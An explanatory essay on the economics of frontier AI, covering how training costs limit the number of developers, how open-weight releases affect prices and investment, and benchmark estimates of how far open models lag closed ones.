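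The count of sixteen is weaker evidence against natural monopoly than it seems, because GPT-4 was by then 20 months old and an old model is easier to match than the current best. The close ranking at the top and xAI's quick rise are stronger evidence. But Korinek and Vipra conclude from xAI's rise that the market was open to "someone willing to spend the requisite amounts", and few people can spend that much.

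Many observers thought prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models. This resembles the competition that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described in 1883, in which two firms with identical products undercut each other until the price equals marginal cost. At that price neither firm recovers its training costs. One eventually leaves and the survivor can charge more, so a price war can concentrate a market. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying in the market contributed to the effective takeovers of three start-ups in 2024. In one, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence.

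### How fixed cost limits the number of firms

In 1838, the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published a model of competition that can be used to calculate how many firms a market can support. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price then settles where buyers take everything produced. Cournot's model fits AI reasonably well because developers must commit to data centres a year or two before they know how much demand there will be.

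Let the price be P = a − bQ, where Q is total output, a is the most that any buyer would pay, and b is how fast the price falls as output grows. Each of n identical firms pays a marginal cost c per unit and a fixed cost F for training. A firm that produces q earns (a − bQ − c)q before paying F. It expands until one more unit would add nothing to this amount, which happens when a − c − bQ − bq = 0. Since the firms are identical, Q = nq, and so:

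- each firm produces q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1));
- the markup of price over marginal cost is P − c = (a − c) / (n + 1);
- each firm earns (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²) before paying F.

New firms enter as long as these earnings cover F, so the market can hold n firms only if

n + 1 ≤ (a − c) / √(bF).

For example, with the invented values a − c = 10, b = 1 and F = 4, the right-hand side is 5, so four firms survive. Each sells 2 units at a markup of 2 and earns 4, exactly enough to pay for training. With five firms, each would earn about 2.8, too little to cover the cost of training.

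If the training cost quadruples to 16 and nothing else changes, only one firm remains and the markup rises to 5. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites an estimate that frontier training costs have been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, which would quadruple them in about 19 months. The market has also been growing, which makes room for more firms, but in Cournot's model the number of firms rises less than in proportion to the size of the market (*Static Models of Oligopoly*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business). In the illustration, quadrupling only the number of customers would make room for nine firms, not the sixteen that proportional growth would give. If training costs and the number of customers grow at the same rate, the number of firms does not change. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether the required investment or expected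 profits will grow faster.

Dario Amodei cited the Cournot model when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in early 2026 how AI companies would make a profit. Amodei expects the AI industry to resemble cloud computing, with "three, maybe four" firms, because entry takes so much money and expertise, and because a firm that spent $100 billion to enter would lower the margins that had attracted it. He expects moderate profits, and thinks that models differ more than cloud services do, which should help keep margins above zero.

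Patel objected that the three leading firms were losing money. Amodei answered with a hypothetical model that costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion. The model earns a $2 billion profit, but its developer loses money because it is already spending $10 billion on the next one. He expects companies to become profitable when training budgets level off. Amodei sells closed models, so he has good reason to tell investors that margins will last, but less reason to predict an oligopoly in public. He joked that his lawyers never want him to say "monopoly".

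### What a free rival changes

Suppose, in the same illustration, that hosts also sell a somewhat weaker open model so cheaply that no customer will pay a closed developer a markup above 1. At a markup of 1, customers buy 9 units, so the closed developers share a total margin of 9. Two developers would get 4.5 each, enough to cover the training cost of 4, but three would get only 3 each.

| Invented case | Closed developers that survive | Markup | Their total training cost |
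|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models only | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Closed models only, training costs four times as much | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Closed models only, four times as many customers | 9 | 1 | 36 |
| Open models cap the markup at 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Open models cap the markup at 0.4 | 0 | – | 0 |

Open models can therefore lower prices and still reduce the number of frontier developers. With the cap at 1, customers pay less and use more AI, but half of the closed developers are gone. With the cap at 0.4, the total margin is 3.84, which is too little for even one closed developer to pay for training.

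The drop in training costs from 16 to 8 is not evidence that the frontier slows down, although it resembles Ball's argument. The model assumes that each developer spends 4, so the two that remain still spend that amount, and the money saved would have paid for two more versions of the same thing. *Static Models of Oligopoly* explains why too many firms can enter a market. A new firm takes some of its sales from existing ones, so entry can be profitable even when it adds little for customers. In an example in these lecture notes, seven firms enter a market where three would be best. By the same method, the best number in the AI illustration without open models is two, but four enter.

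That result is less reassuring if the firms are not identical. The illustration leaves out that four laboratories may try four different research ideas, that customers may like having a choice, and that a government may prefer not to depend on two suppliers.

It also treats the cap as fixed, but the cap depends on how much better the closed models are. The markup is capped at 1 because that is the most customers will pay for the closed developers' lead. If the lead were worth 2 to them, all four closed developers would survive. The open model would also have less effect if demand grew. With four times as many customers, competition among nine closed developers would already bring the markup down to 1, so the same open model would not drive any of them out.

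The biggest omission is that open developers also have to pay for training. If one of them keeps up with the two remaining closed developers, three companies are training frontier models, which is still fewer than four. If it runs out of money, its last model will gradually fall behind, and the closed developers can raise their prices again.

### The frontier and the market just behind it

A market can have few firms at the frontier and many just behind it. Two developers might have the best models while a dozen others, open and closed, sell last year's level of capability for little more than it costs to run. Having only two leaders would make little difference to a company that uses AI to sort invoices, because last year's capability would be enough for that work.

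Weaker open models do not limit what closed developers can charge a company that needs the very best model, perhaps to find flaws in its software before attackers do. If closed developers can charge such customers separately, open models might make these customers worse off by driving some closed developers out of the market. With the illustration's numbers and no cap, two firms would set a markup of 3.3, compared with 2 for four firms.

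Korinek and Vipra also warn about the political power that could come from leading at the frontier. If a developer builds a system that can do any mental work a person can, the market for that system could become the entire economy, and its owner would then have power far beyond business. Korinek and Vipra call this scenario speculative but think economists should prepare for it. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of their paper for a general audience, argues that market forces alone will not direct AI toward the benefit of society. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports that Amodei is uneasy about how power in the industry became concentrated "overnight" and by accident.

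Cheap models one step behind would protect most customers from high prices, but they might do little to balance that kind of power, especially if the leading system were helping to build its own successor. Korinek and Vipra suggest encouraging open models to counteract concentration, but accept that open release would no longer be feasible if models became dangerous enough. The most capable models are the most likely to be that dangerous, so this remedy could become unavailable when concentration matters most.

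### Four possible markets

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, an analysis published in December by a senior fellow at Mozilla, treats the future structure of the market as unsettled. Gahntz asks how interchangeable models will become (commoditisation) and how much money a company will need to build a competitive one (capital barriers). The answers give four scenarios:

| | Low capital barriers | High capital barriers |
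|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | *Generic AI*: training and running costs fall sharply, many companies catch up, and AI models become like medicines whose patents have expired | *Brent Crude AI*: models are as alike as barrels of oil, but only a few very large companies can afford to produce them |
| **Models remain different** | *Specialized Frontiers*: general models become largely interchangeable, but companies with their own data keep a lead in particular fields | *Big AI*: each generation needs more computing power, data and money than the last, and only the largest technology companies can keep up |

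According to Gahntz, only the Big AI scenario justifies the very high valuations of the frontier developers, because they can expect the profits of an oligopoly only in that scenario. Companies that build applications do best when models are cheap and interchangeable.

Open release mainly affects the answer to the first question. It gives customers a close substitute for closed models, but does much less to lower the cost of training the next frontier model. If that cost stays high, open release would move the market from Big AI toward Brent Crude AI, where prices are low but there are still few producers. The market would reach Generic AI only if training also became much cheaper.

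*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that models are becoming commodities. Each extra dollar of training was buying a smaller advantage over open competitors, it says, and closed developers never had much of an advantage in data, because most training text is public. If this is right, catching up is getting easier, but the paper's own figure for training costs shows that leading is getting more expensive. The paper also says that open models became serious competitors at the frontier with Meta's first Llama in February 2023, which is hard to accept. Korinek and Vipra judged that model to be clearly below the frontier, and thought that Meta gave it away because this was the only way for it to matter.

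### Closed release or training cost?

If every frontier developer had to publish its weights, training would still be expensive, and developers would probably have less revenue to pay for it. Few companies would train frontier models, perhaps fewer than now. In the entry formula, the number of firms depends on the training cost, the size of the market and the margin, so an oligopoly of developers could arise whether or not they had to publish their weights.

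If those few developers keep their models closed, they can also remain the only sellers, because a closed developer decides who may offer its model. By contrast, several hosts were selling access to K3 on the day its weights came out, so customers could choose among sellers even though only one company had trained the model.

Secrecy can also make it more expensive for newcomers to catch up. Korinek and Vipra note that most laboratories shared their findings about model design fairly freely before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that the later secrecy made entry harder. In the illustration, cutting the training cost from 4 to 1 makes room for nine firms. Public weights and published research can also reduce a newcomer's costs, but, as with Thinking Machines, they mostly reduce the cost of catching up. They therefore add competitors behind the frontier more reliably than at it.

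Some of what ties customers to a supplier would remain if its model were released openly. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a company that builds a product on another company's model. Its staff gradually learn the model's strengths and failures and how best to adapt it, and much of this knowledge may be useless with a different model. This can also happen with downloaded weights. Shared tools and published settings make it easier to switch, but the staff still have to learn how the new model behaves.

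Chips and cloud computing could stay concentrated even if all weights were public. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra found the market for chips far more concentrated than the market for models, and cited an estimate from early that year that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Some large companies design their own chips. But both open and closed models need advanced chips, so a chip maker with few competitors can raise its prices and take some of the money that customers save on models.

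Many cloud companies also build models or own shares in developers. Economists call it vertical integration when one company controls several stages of production. Korinek and Vipra warn that such a company could restrict its rivals' access to computers, or build its own model into office software that people already use. When they wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models. They point out that integration can also lower prices, because a single company has no reason to add a separate markup at each stage.

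Gahntz concludes that chip and computing providers win in all four scenarios. The illustration suggests that they may not always gain from open release. With open models, customers use 9 units instead of 8, but closed developers train two models instead of four. Chip makers would then sell more chips for running models and fewer for training them, unless new open developers bought the training chips that closed developers no longer needed.

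## Economic theory: how openness changes the incentive to invest and to release

The Cournot illustration assumes that a surviving developer eventually earns back its training cost, but it leaves out how long that takes. Dean Ball's June 2026 essay, *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*, stressed that a developer has only a few months to recover much of that cost. Ball had recently announced a move to OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball also objected to limits on who could buy new models, arguing that nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved companies.

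### How long a lead has to last

Suppose a model costs C to develop and earns m a month, after running costs, while it leads and nothing afterwards. The developer breaks even if the lead lasts C / m months. With illustrative values of $10 billion for C and $1.5 billion for m, that is about 6.7 months.

The answer depends heavily on what else happens:

| Illustrative case | Lead needed to recover $10 billion |
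|---|---|
| The model earns $1.5 billion a month while it leads and nothing afterwards | 6.7 months |
| It also earns $300 million a month for a year after a rival catches up | 4.3 months |
| Its earnings start at $1.5 billion a month and grow by 10% each month | 5.4 months |
| One new model in four never leads and earns nothing, so the others must pay for it | 8.9 months |
| A slightly weaker open model cuts earnings during the lead to $1 billion a month | 10 months |

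An open rival differs most from a closed one in its effect on later revenue. Either can end a developer's lead, but a closed rival may share the market with the developer, leaving both with some income. When the rival is open, many hosts can sell the same capability for little more than it costs to run, and the $300 million a month could disappear. In the example, losing that revenue would lengthen the necessary lead by 2.4 months.

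Market growth helps a developer recover the cost of its current model, but the next model will probably cost more. If earnings doubled each year while development costs grew 2.4-fold, the necessary lead would rise from 6.7 months to 8 months in one year. If earnings grew faster than costs, it would fall. Revenue can grow much faster than in this example. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by about the middle of 2026 (Evans, 2026).

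Revenue is a poor measure of how quickly a developer recovers the cost of a model. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI took in about $1.5 billion a month while GPT-5 was its leading model, but kept about a third of that after paying for computing power. At $500 million a month, OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover the roughly $5 billion it spent on research and development in the four months before release. GPT-5's successor arrived after four months, and by then Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also a closed model, had arguably overtaken it. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that research spending can't be cleanly divided between models, and some of the work on GPT-5 will also help later ones.

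### Why theory does not settle the direction

Ball's argument is a version of the economist Joseph Schumpeter's in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). Schumpeter argued that firms innovate because they expect to earn unusually high profits until others copy them, and that these profits also help pay for the research. If competitors copied everything immediately, prices would be low, but firms would have little reason to invent anything new.

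Kenneth Arrow concluded instead, in 1962, that an invention is worth less to a company that already has a monopoly than to a newcomer. The monopolist's new product replaces its old one, so the company gains only the difference between the two profits. A newcomer has no old product to replace and gains the whole profit.

Suppose a monopolist's current model still earns $1 billion a month. A new one would cost $10 billion and earn $1.5 billion a month, only $500 million more. The new model would have to lead for 20 months to justify its cost to the monopolist, but only 6.7 months to justify it to a newcomer with no existing revenue to replace.

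Now suppose somebody publishes an open model that matches the monopolist's current one, and the current model's earnings fall to zero. Like the newcomer, the monopolist then has no earnings to lose by releasing a new model, so a lead of 6.7 months is enough to make training one worthwhile. But if open developers can match the new model in five months, anyone who trains it loses money. An open model can therefore encourage investment by wiping out the old model's earnings, or discourage it by matching the new one too soon.

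Arrow's comparison assumes that nobody else will invent the new product. But if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google waits, one of the others may take its customers. Closed competitors therefore already provide much of the pressure that an open model would put on a monopolist, so the argument that open release encourages frontier investment is weaker than the example suggests.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, tried to reconcile the two views. They studied British industries from 1973 to 1994, measuring competition by profit margins and innovation by patents, weighted by citations. As competition increased, innovation rose up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U.

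Their explanation depends on how close the competitors are in technology. Two firms with equally good technology have more reason to pull ahead when competition reduces what they earn by staying level. A firm that has fallen behind has less reason to catch up, because competition would take most of the reward for doing so. When competition is weak, firms can stay level for a long time, and more competition mostly makes them innovate. When it is intense, one firm soon pulls ahead, so the typical industry has a firm that lags behind, and more competition further weakens that firm's incentive to innovate.

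The leading closed developers resemble the level firms, since a cheaper model just behind them gives them a reason to move ahead. Developers that have to catch up with a free model are more like the followers. However, the theory assumes that a firm one step ahead stops innovating until another catches up, whereas frontier developers start on the next model immediately. In the British data, a follower's patents also count as innovation even when they bring it closer to the leader without advancing the frontier. The inverted U shows that Ball's mechanism can dominate, but not where frontier AI lies on the curve.

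### What makes a company publish its model

The examples above assume an open model already exists, but some company has to pay for it and then decide to give it away. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) examines that decision using patents, benchmark scores and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and then builds a theory to explain the results.

Patent applications show how widely companies might use language models. Habibi mapped companies' research using nearly 1.4 million American applications filed between 2019 and 2023, and found that many quite different companies were working on technologies close to language models. IBM had the most applications involving language generation, but they covered only a quarter of the technical categories that appeared in such applications. Others are therefore likely to develop most uses of a company's model, even if the company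 is very large.

To study release decisions, Habibi compared 86 models with the best open model available when each came out, using scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. A lead ten points larger, on a 100-point scale, was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer would publish the model. Among models with the same lead, the score itself made almost no difference. Companies were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish than other organisations, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to publish than other companies.

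These are correlations in a small sample that excludes models without a published score. The paper is dated two days after DeepSeek released R1, so its data do not cover the many Chinese open models that followed. Kimi K3 fits the pattern badly, because Moonshot published it even though it was well ahead of earlier open models.

#### The LLaMA result

The paper also examines whether open release stimulates research, using Meta's first LLaMA model, released on 24 February 2023. Habibi followed about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models, excluding Meta's own staff, and compared them with about 4,800 programmers who worked on popular projects outside AI. Habibi measured each person's weekly GitHub activity relative to their own average before the release.

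The researchers' activity fell in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, then rose for several weeks before levelling off. Habibi's main estimate of the increase over the comparison group is about 120%, with a range of 40% to 140% depending on the period and method. When Habibi ended the count just before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, to exclude its influence, the estimates were 34% and 62%. Contributions to public projects rose clearly among academics, but not among researchers in industry. Companies may have used LLaMA without sharing much of the resulting work.

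Habibi considers a causal effect plausible but does not make a strong claim. Language-model researchers were already becoming more active before LLaMA's release, and the paper has no direct record of who used the model. ChatGPT had also caused a surge of interest in language models three months earlier, which would have affected AI researchers far more than the comparison group, people writing web software. The result remains after adjusting for earlier trends, but the adjustments cannot fully separate LLaMA's effect from that of other events in AI that spring.

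Even if LLaMA caused the whole increase, more code on GitHub does not necessarily mean faster progress at the frontier. LLaMA was much cheaper to experiment with than a model the size of K3, and many of the researchers were adapting an existing model. The result supports the claim that open release helps developers build on each other's work, but we cannot use it to compare that benefit with any loss of funding for training.

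#### A theory of release

In Habibi's theory, a company owns a model that is better than the best open one, along with a certain share of the products that could use it. If it keeps the model closed, it can use the model in its own products and sell access to everyone else. If it publishes, it gives up those sales, but outsiders help improve the model. From one period to the next, the model's quality q becomes:

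- q + ψK if the model is closed, where K is the computing power the company uses in its own products and ψ is how effectively this work improves the model;
- q + ψK + φK′ if the model is open, where K′ is the computing power outsiders use with it and φ is how effectively their work improves it.

A company with a small lead gains more by publishing its model than by selling access, because few customers would pay much for a slightly better model. Above a certain lead, selling access is worth more than the outside help that publishing brings. A company can therefore support open development when it is slightly ahead and oppose it once it is far ahead. In one of the paper's calculations, a company with a large lead gains if φ falls, for instance because a new law makes open collaboration harder.

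Openness first rises and then falls with company size, measured as the share of suitable products that the company owns. A small company has few products to improve and needs the revenue from access. A medium-sized company has many products that would benefit from outside work. A company that owns nearly all the products does most of the useful work itself, so outsiders add little. This pattern comes from numerical examples with invented values, and the paper does not estimate the size at which openness peaks. Habibi finds the pattern consistent with the greater openness of Google, Meta and Microsoft, which were large but owned only a modest share of the possible uses.

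In theory, as the free model improves, developing a better one generally becomes less profitable, and eventually only larger companies find it worthwhile. This supports Ball's mechanism and suggests that smaller developers would drop out first. A closed developer also has a reason to charge less than the price that would maximize its current profit. Customers who switch to the open model help improve it, so a low price today slows down a future competitor.

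The theory assumes that outside users make an open model substantially better. They can produce useful tools and specialised versions, but few could train the next K3. If their contributions are small, the theory predicts less voluntary release than in its examples.

### When compulsory openness can backfire

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues analyse openness as part of a developer's pricing strategy. An incumbent developer supplies a model to a deployer, a company that adapts it into an application for users. In the first period the incumbent has no competitor and chooses a high or low fee. It also decides how much technical information and how many tools to make public, and what rights to grant. In the second period a new developer offers another model at the low fee, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

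Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer puts more work into its application and users use it more. But published tools and designs also make the competing model cheaper to adapt. The deployer's experience has the opposite effect, because in the basic version it helps only with the incumbent's model. In the second period, adapting a model to quality Q costs:

- cQ² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)] if the deployer stays with the incumbent;
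- cQ² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)] if it switches.

Here Q₁ is the amount of adaptation in the first period, k is how strongly that experience lowers later costs, and η₁ is the incumbent's openness in the first period. In the second period, both developers choose the same openness, η₂, and charge the same fee, so the deployer stays if kQ₁ ≥ η₁, meaning that what it has learned about the incumbent's model is worth at least as much as the published material that helps it switch.

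This gives the incumbent three strategies. In *Harvest*, it charges the high fee, publishes as much as possible and accepts that the deployer will leave. In *Defend*, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness enough to make switching unattractive. In *Dominate*, it charges the low fee to encourage use, and the deployer gains so much experience that the incumbent can be more open without losing the deployer.

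The best strategy depends on k. With the values that Xu and colleagues use for several of their charts, where openness can be at most 1.5, their formulas give these results:

| Strength of learning, k | Strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Adaptation, first and second periods | Supplier in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1, then 14.1 | New developer |
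| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.7, then 7.6 | Incumbent |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4, then 13.6 | Incumbent |

These illustrations do not come from any real market. They show that a developer can become less open and then more open as its customers become less likely to leave. A very open model can come from a company that has given up on keeping its customers or from one that is confident of keeping them.

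#### The openness trap

If a law required the incumbent to be fully open in the first period, an incumbent already following Harvest would change nothing. One following Defend would have to publish more while charging the same fee, and total welfare would rise. Xu and colleagues define welfare as the profits of both developers and the deployer plus the benefit to users.

The trap can arise under Dominate. The incumbent charged a low fee only because it expected to keep the deployer, and full openness makes that impossible. It therefore switches to Harvest and raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5. At k = 0.26, adaptation in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1, although the model is slightly more open. Adaptation in the second period rises from 13.6 to 14.1 because switching is easier. The early loss outweighs the later gain, so welfare falls by about 3%.

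But at k = 0.25, where the incumbent also chooses Dominate, the same law raises welfare by about 6%. With these values, the trap occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, and the model doesn't cover higher values of k.

The trap can also disappear if some of the deployer's experience carries over to the other developer's model. The incumbent then finds it harder to keep the deployer and has less reason to offer a low fee. Xu and colleagues represent this transferable experience with a second learning coefficient. In their example, the trap disappears once this coefficient exceeds about 0.005, roughly a fiftieth of the coefficient for experience with the incumbent's own model. A team that has learned how to test an AI product, collect users' complaints and prepare data could probably reuse more of its experience than that. With other values in the example, the trap might survive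 more transfer, but it seems a weak objection to openness unless adaptation has to start almost from scratch with each new model. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how much experience transfers by giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing their costs of adapting that model and a competitor's, but they have not run the experiment.

The results on subsidies follow the same logic. A government might pay part of the deployer's fee to encourage the use of AI. In one example, a subsidy of 0.5 per unit of use can lead the incumbent to raise its fee from 0.8 to 2.5 and become less open. The deployer then pays 2 after the subsidy, up from 0.8, and adapts the model less. With weaker learning, a small subsidy can instead move the incumbent from Defend to Harvest, which benefits both developers, the deployer and users, not counting the cost to taxpayers. This subsidy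 applies to each use of a model, so the results do not directly apply to grants of computing power, such as the kind signatories of the open-weights letter wanted.

The model also assumes that the incumbent sets the price of its own AI model, even when that AI model is very open. This assumption does not fit weights released under a permissive licence, because any host can offer them for less. It fits K3 somewhat better, because Moonshot's licence could give the company some influence over the prices that larger hosts charge.

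### Setting a legal threshold for openness

A law may let developers choose between qualifying as open and accepting extra duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of rule in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. In their analysis, a generalist developer has already built a model and chooses how open to make it, from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (fully open). A specialist then adapts it to a field such as medicine or law. The regulator sets how open a model must be to count as open source and the penalty for falling short, which can represent the cost of complying with the extra duties.

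The generalist and the specialist first bargain over how to divide the revenue from a closed model. Let δ be the generalist's share, ω the model's openness, and c a measure of running costs. The specialist keeps a fraction 1 − δ(1 − ω) of the revenue, so it keeps everything when the model is fully open. Improving the model by an amount Δ costs it Δ²/ω, because a more open model is easier to work on. It also pays cω per unit of performance to run the model itself. The specialist continues until the extra revenue equals the extra cost:

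1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω = 2Δ/ω, and so Δ = ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω] / 2.

If the generalist's share is one half and c is 0.01, the specialist improves the model by 0.03 at an openness of 0.1, by 0.19 at 0.5 and by 0.50 at full openness. The specialist therefore has a strong interest in openness. The generalist may not, because full openness leaves it with only indirect benefits, such as a better reputation.

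Qiu and colleagues find that, without regulation, the generalist is more likely to close its model when the model's initial performance is higher. A strong model can earn a lot of revenue before any specialist improves it, while a weak one may need outside help to attract customers. This agrees with Habibi's finding that developers with a larger lead publish less, although the two papers measure performance differently.

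With regulation, the outcome depends on how the penalty compares with what the generalist would lose by meeting the threshold:

- If the penalty is too small, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays. Both companies can lose without any gain in openness, and an extreme combination of threshold and penalty can drive the generalist out of the market.
- If the initial model is weak, a suitable penalty can benefit both companies. The generalist opens the model partly, the specialist improves it considerably, and the penalty changes the revenue bargain in the generalist's favour.
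- If the initial model is strong, an effective penalty makes the generalist worse off and the specialist better off, because the specialist can adapt the model more cheaply.

The penalty therefore has to rise with the model's performance. If revenue is divided equally, the threshold is halfway along the scale and the other values come from one of the paper's examples, the penalty must be about 0.34 for a model whose initial performance is 0.5, and about 3.4 for a model ten times as good. These figures are approximate because they ignore the specialist's improvement, which is small compared with the performance of a strong model. A fixed fine large enough to persuade the developer of a mediocre model could be too small to persuade the developer of the best one.

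The result for strong models suggests that requiring frontier developers to open their models would usually transfer money from the original developer to the companies that build on its work. The analysis does not cover whether the developer would still have trained the model under such a rule, because the model already exists when the game begins.

### What the models leave out

None of the three economic models can fully test Ball's claim about investment. Xu and colleagues keep the basic capability of both developers' AI models fixed, and Qiu and colleagues start after the generalist has paid for training. Habibi includes the decision to develop an AI model, but only for one company facing one open alternative. A fuller economic model would let several closed and open developers choose their training budgets, copy some of each other's progress and decide what to publish. It would also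 count what a developer gains by using its best AI model in its own research, since this can repay some of the training cost without any sales.

The welfare calculation by Xu and colleagues also omits security harms. It assumes that more use of an application always benefits its users and harms nobody else, so it would not count hospitals' losses if a criminal adapted a model to break into their systems. The developer would not pay most of those losses, so a company that compares only its own revenue and costs may publish a model even when the wider harm exceeds the benefit. Closed release can also harm others, for example when many organisations depend on one provider and its service fails. Qiu and colleagues say that regulators need to consider the safety risks of more capable models, but their equations do not include those risks.

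The developers in all three papers seek profit. A government may instead pay for open models to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, or because cheap AI helps its manufacturers sell robots. A developer funded this way does not need a lead of 6.7 months, or any revenue, as long as the government keeps paying. Its models could continue to reduce closed developers' profits after a private company would have given up. The government could also forbid a release that its companies would have found profitable, so predictions based on those companies' profits could underestimate or overestimate open releases.

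## Benchmark comparisons: how long a closed lead lasts

In the earlier examples, a developer needed a lead of four to ten months to recover the cost of a model. Researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models, to estimate how long real leads last. They take an open model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. The lag is the time between that date and the open model's release.

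Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for the main open releases since 2024, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. Raschka names the closed model for the last two rows below, and the release dates point to the others:

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Closed model that had reached its score | Lag at release |
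|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | GPT-4o | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1-preview | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

The measured lag depends on the end date chosen. Moonshot was already selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and counting to that day would cut the model's lag to 52 days. A lag also grows until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, 93 days after closed models first reached its level.

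### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can measure several years of progress, because a test hard enough for today's models would have given every 2023 model a score near zero, and today's models would get full marks on one that suited the 2023 models. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark together with the capability of each AI model. The same score therefore counts for more on a harder test, and Epoch can compare models that took different tests. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

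Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That was higher than any closed model had scored by early November 2025, including GPT-5, released on 7 August, but lower than the 153.5 scored by Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November. Counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release, K2.6 lagged by 153 days, or about five months.

But the scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which easily includes Gemini 3 Pro's score. To allow for this, Epoch recalculates the index many times on random samples of the benchmark results and treats an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of them, which is a generous test for the open model. Suppose K2.6 counted as level with the GPT-5.2 models, which scored about 154 and came out in December, but not with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3 and came out on 5 February. Its lag would then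 be 74 days, about half as long.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had been an average of 3.5 months behind closed models since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap for the year so far at four months and 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points. Eight points was roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

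Four months is well within the October interval, and Epoch had changed its method in between, so the increase doesn't show that open models had fallen further behind. The rule for deciding when an open model has caught up also affects the estimate by more than that increase. If an open model has to beat a closed one on the best estimate of its score, and not just in 5% of the samples, the lag rises from four months to six.

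The lag has also varied widely around these averages. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V2, an open model, caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. Yet Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka's index, however, puts the same Llama model 71 days behind.

### Measurements that disagree

An analysis of 17 benchmarks, made after DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, found that open models lagged further behind closed ones on the eight private benchmarks, whose questions were secret, than on the nine public ones. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, R1 crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that o1-preview had crossed in September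 2024, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 crossings, open models were roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

Some of the lag on private tests may come from how it was measured. Testers who want to keep their questions from an open model's developer often run the model on another company's computers, where a faulty set-up can lower its score. Some of the private tests were also not fully private, and closed developers were more likely to benefit. Many benchmarks had not covered every important model, so the analysts used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which crossings to count, and sometimes overruled it. Still, Epoch also reports that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and warns that its estimate may understate the lag for that reason.

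Mozilla estimates from METR's data that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. METR times how long skilled people need for a task, then estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. For closed models, that length was doubling every 5.5 months, so over 4.4 months it grew by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. When the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the best open one should therefore manage tasks of about seven hours.

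In the same fit, open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months. This is a weak forecast because developers that are behind can often copy methods others have found, and copying gets harder as the gap closes.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute therefore put open models' lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down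 from six to ten for most of 2025.

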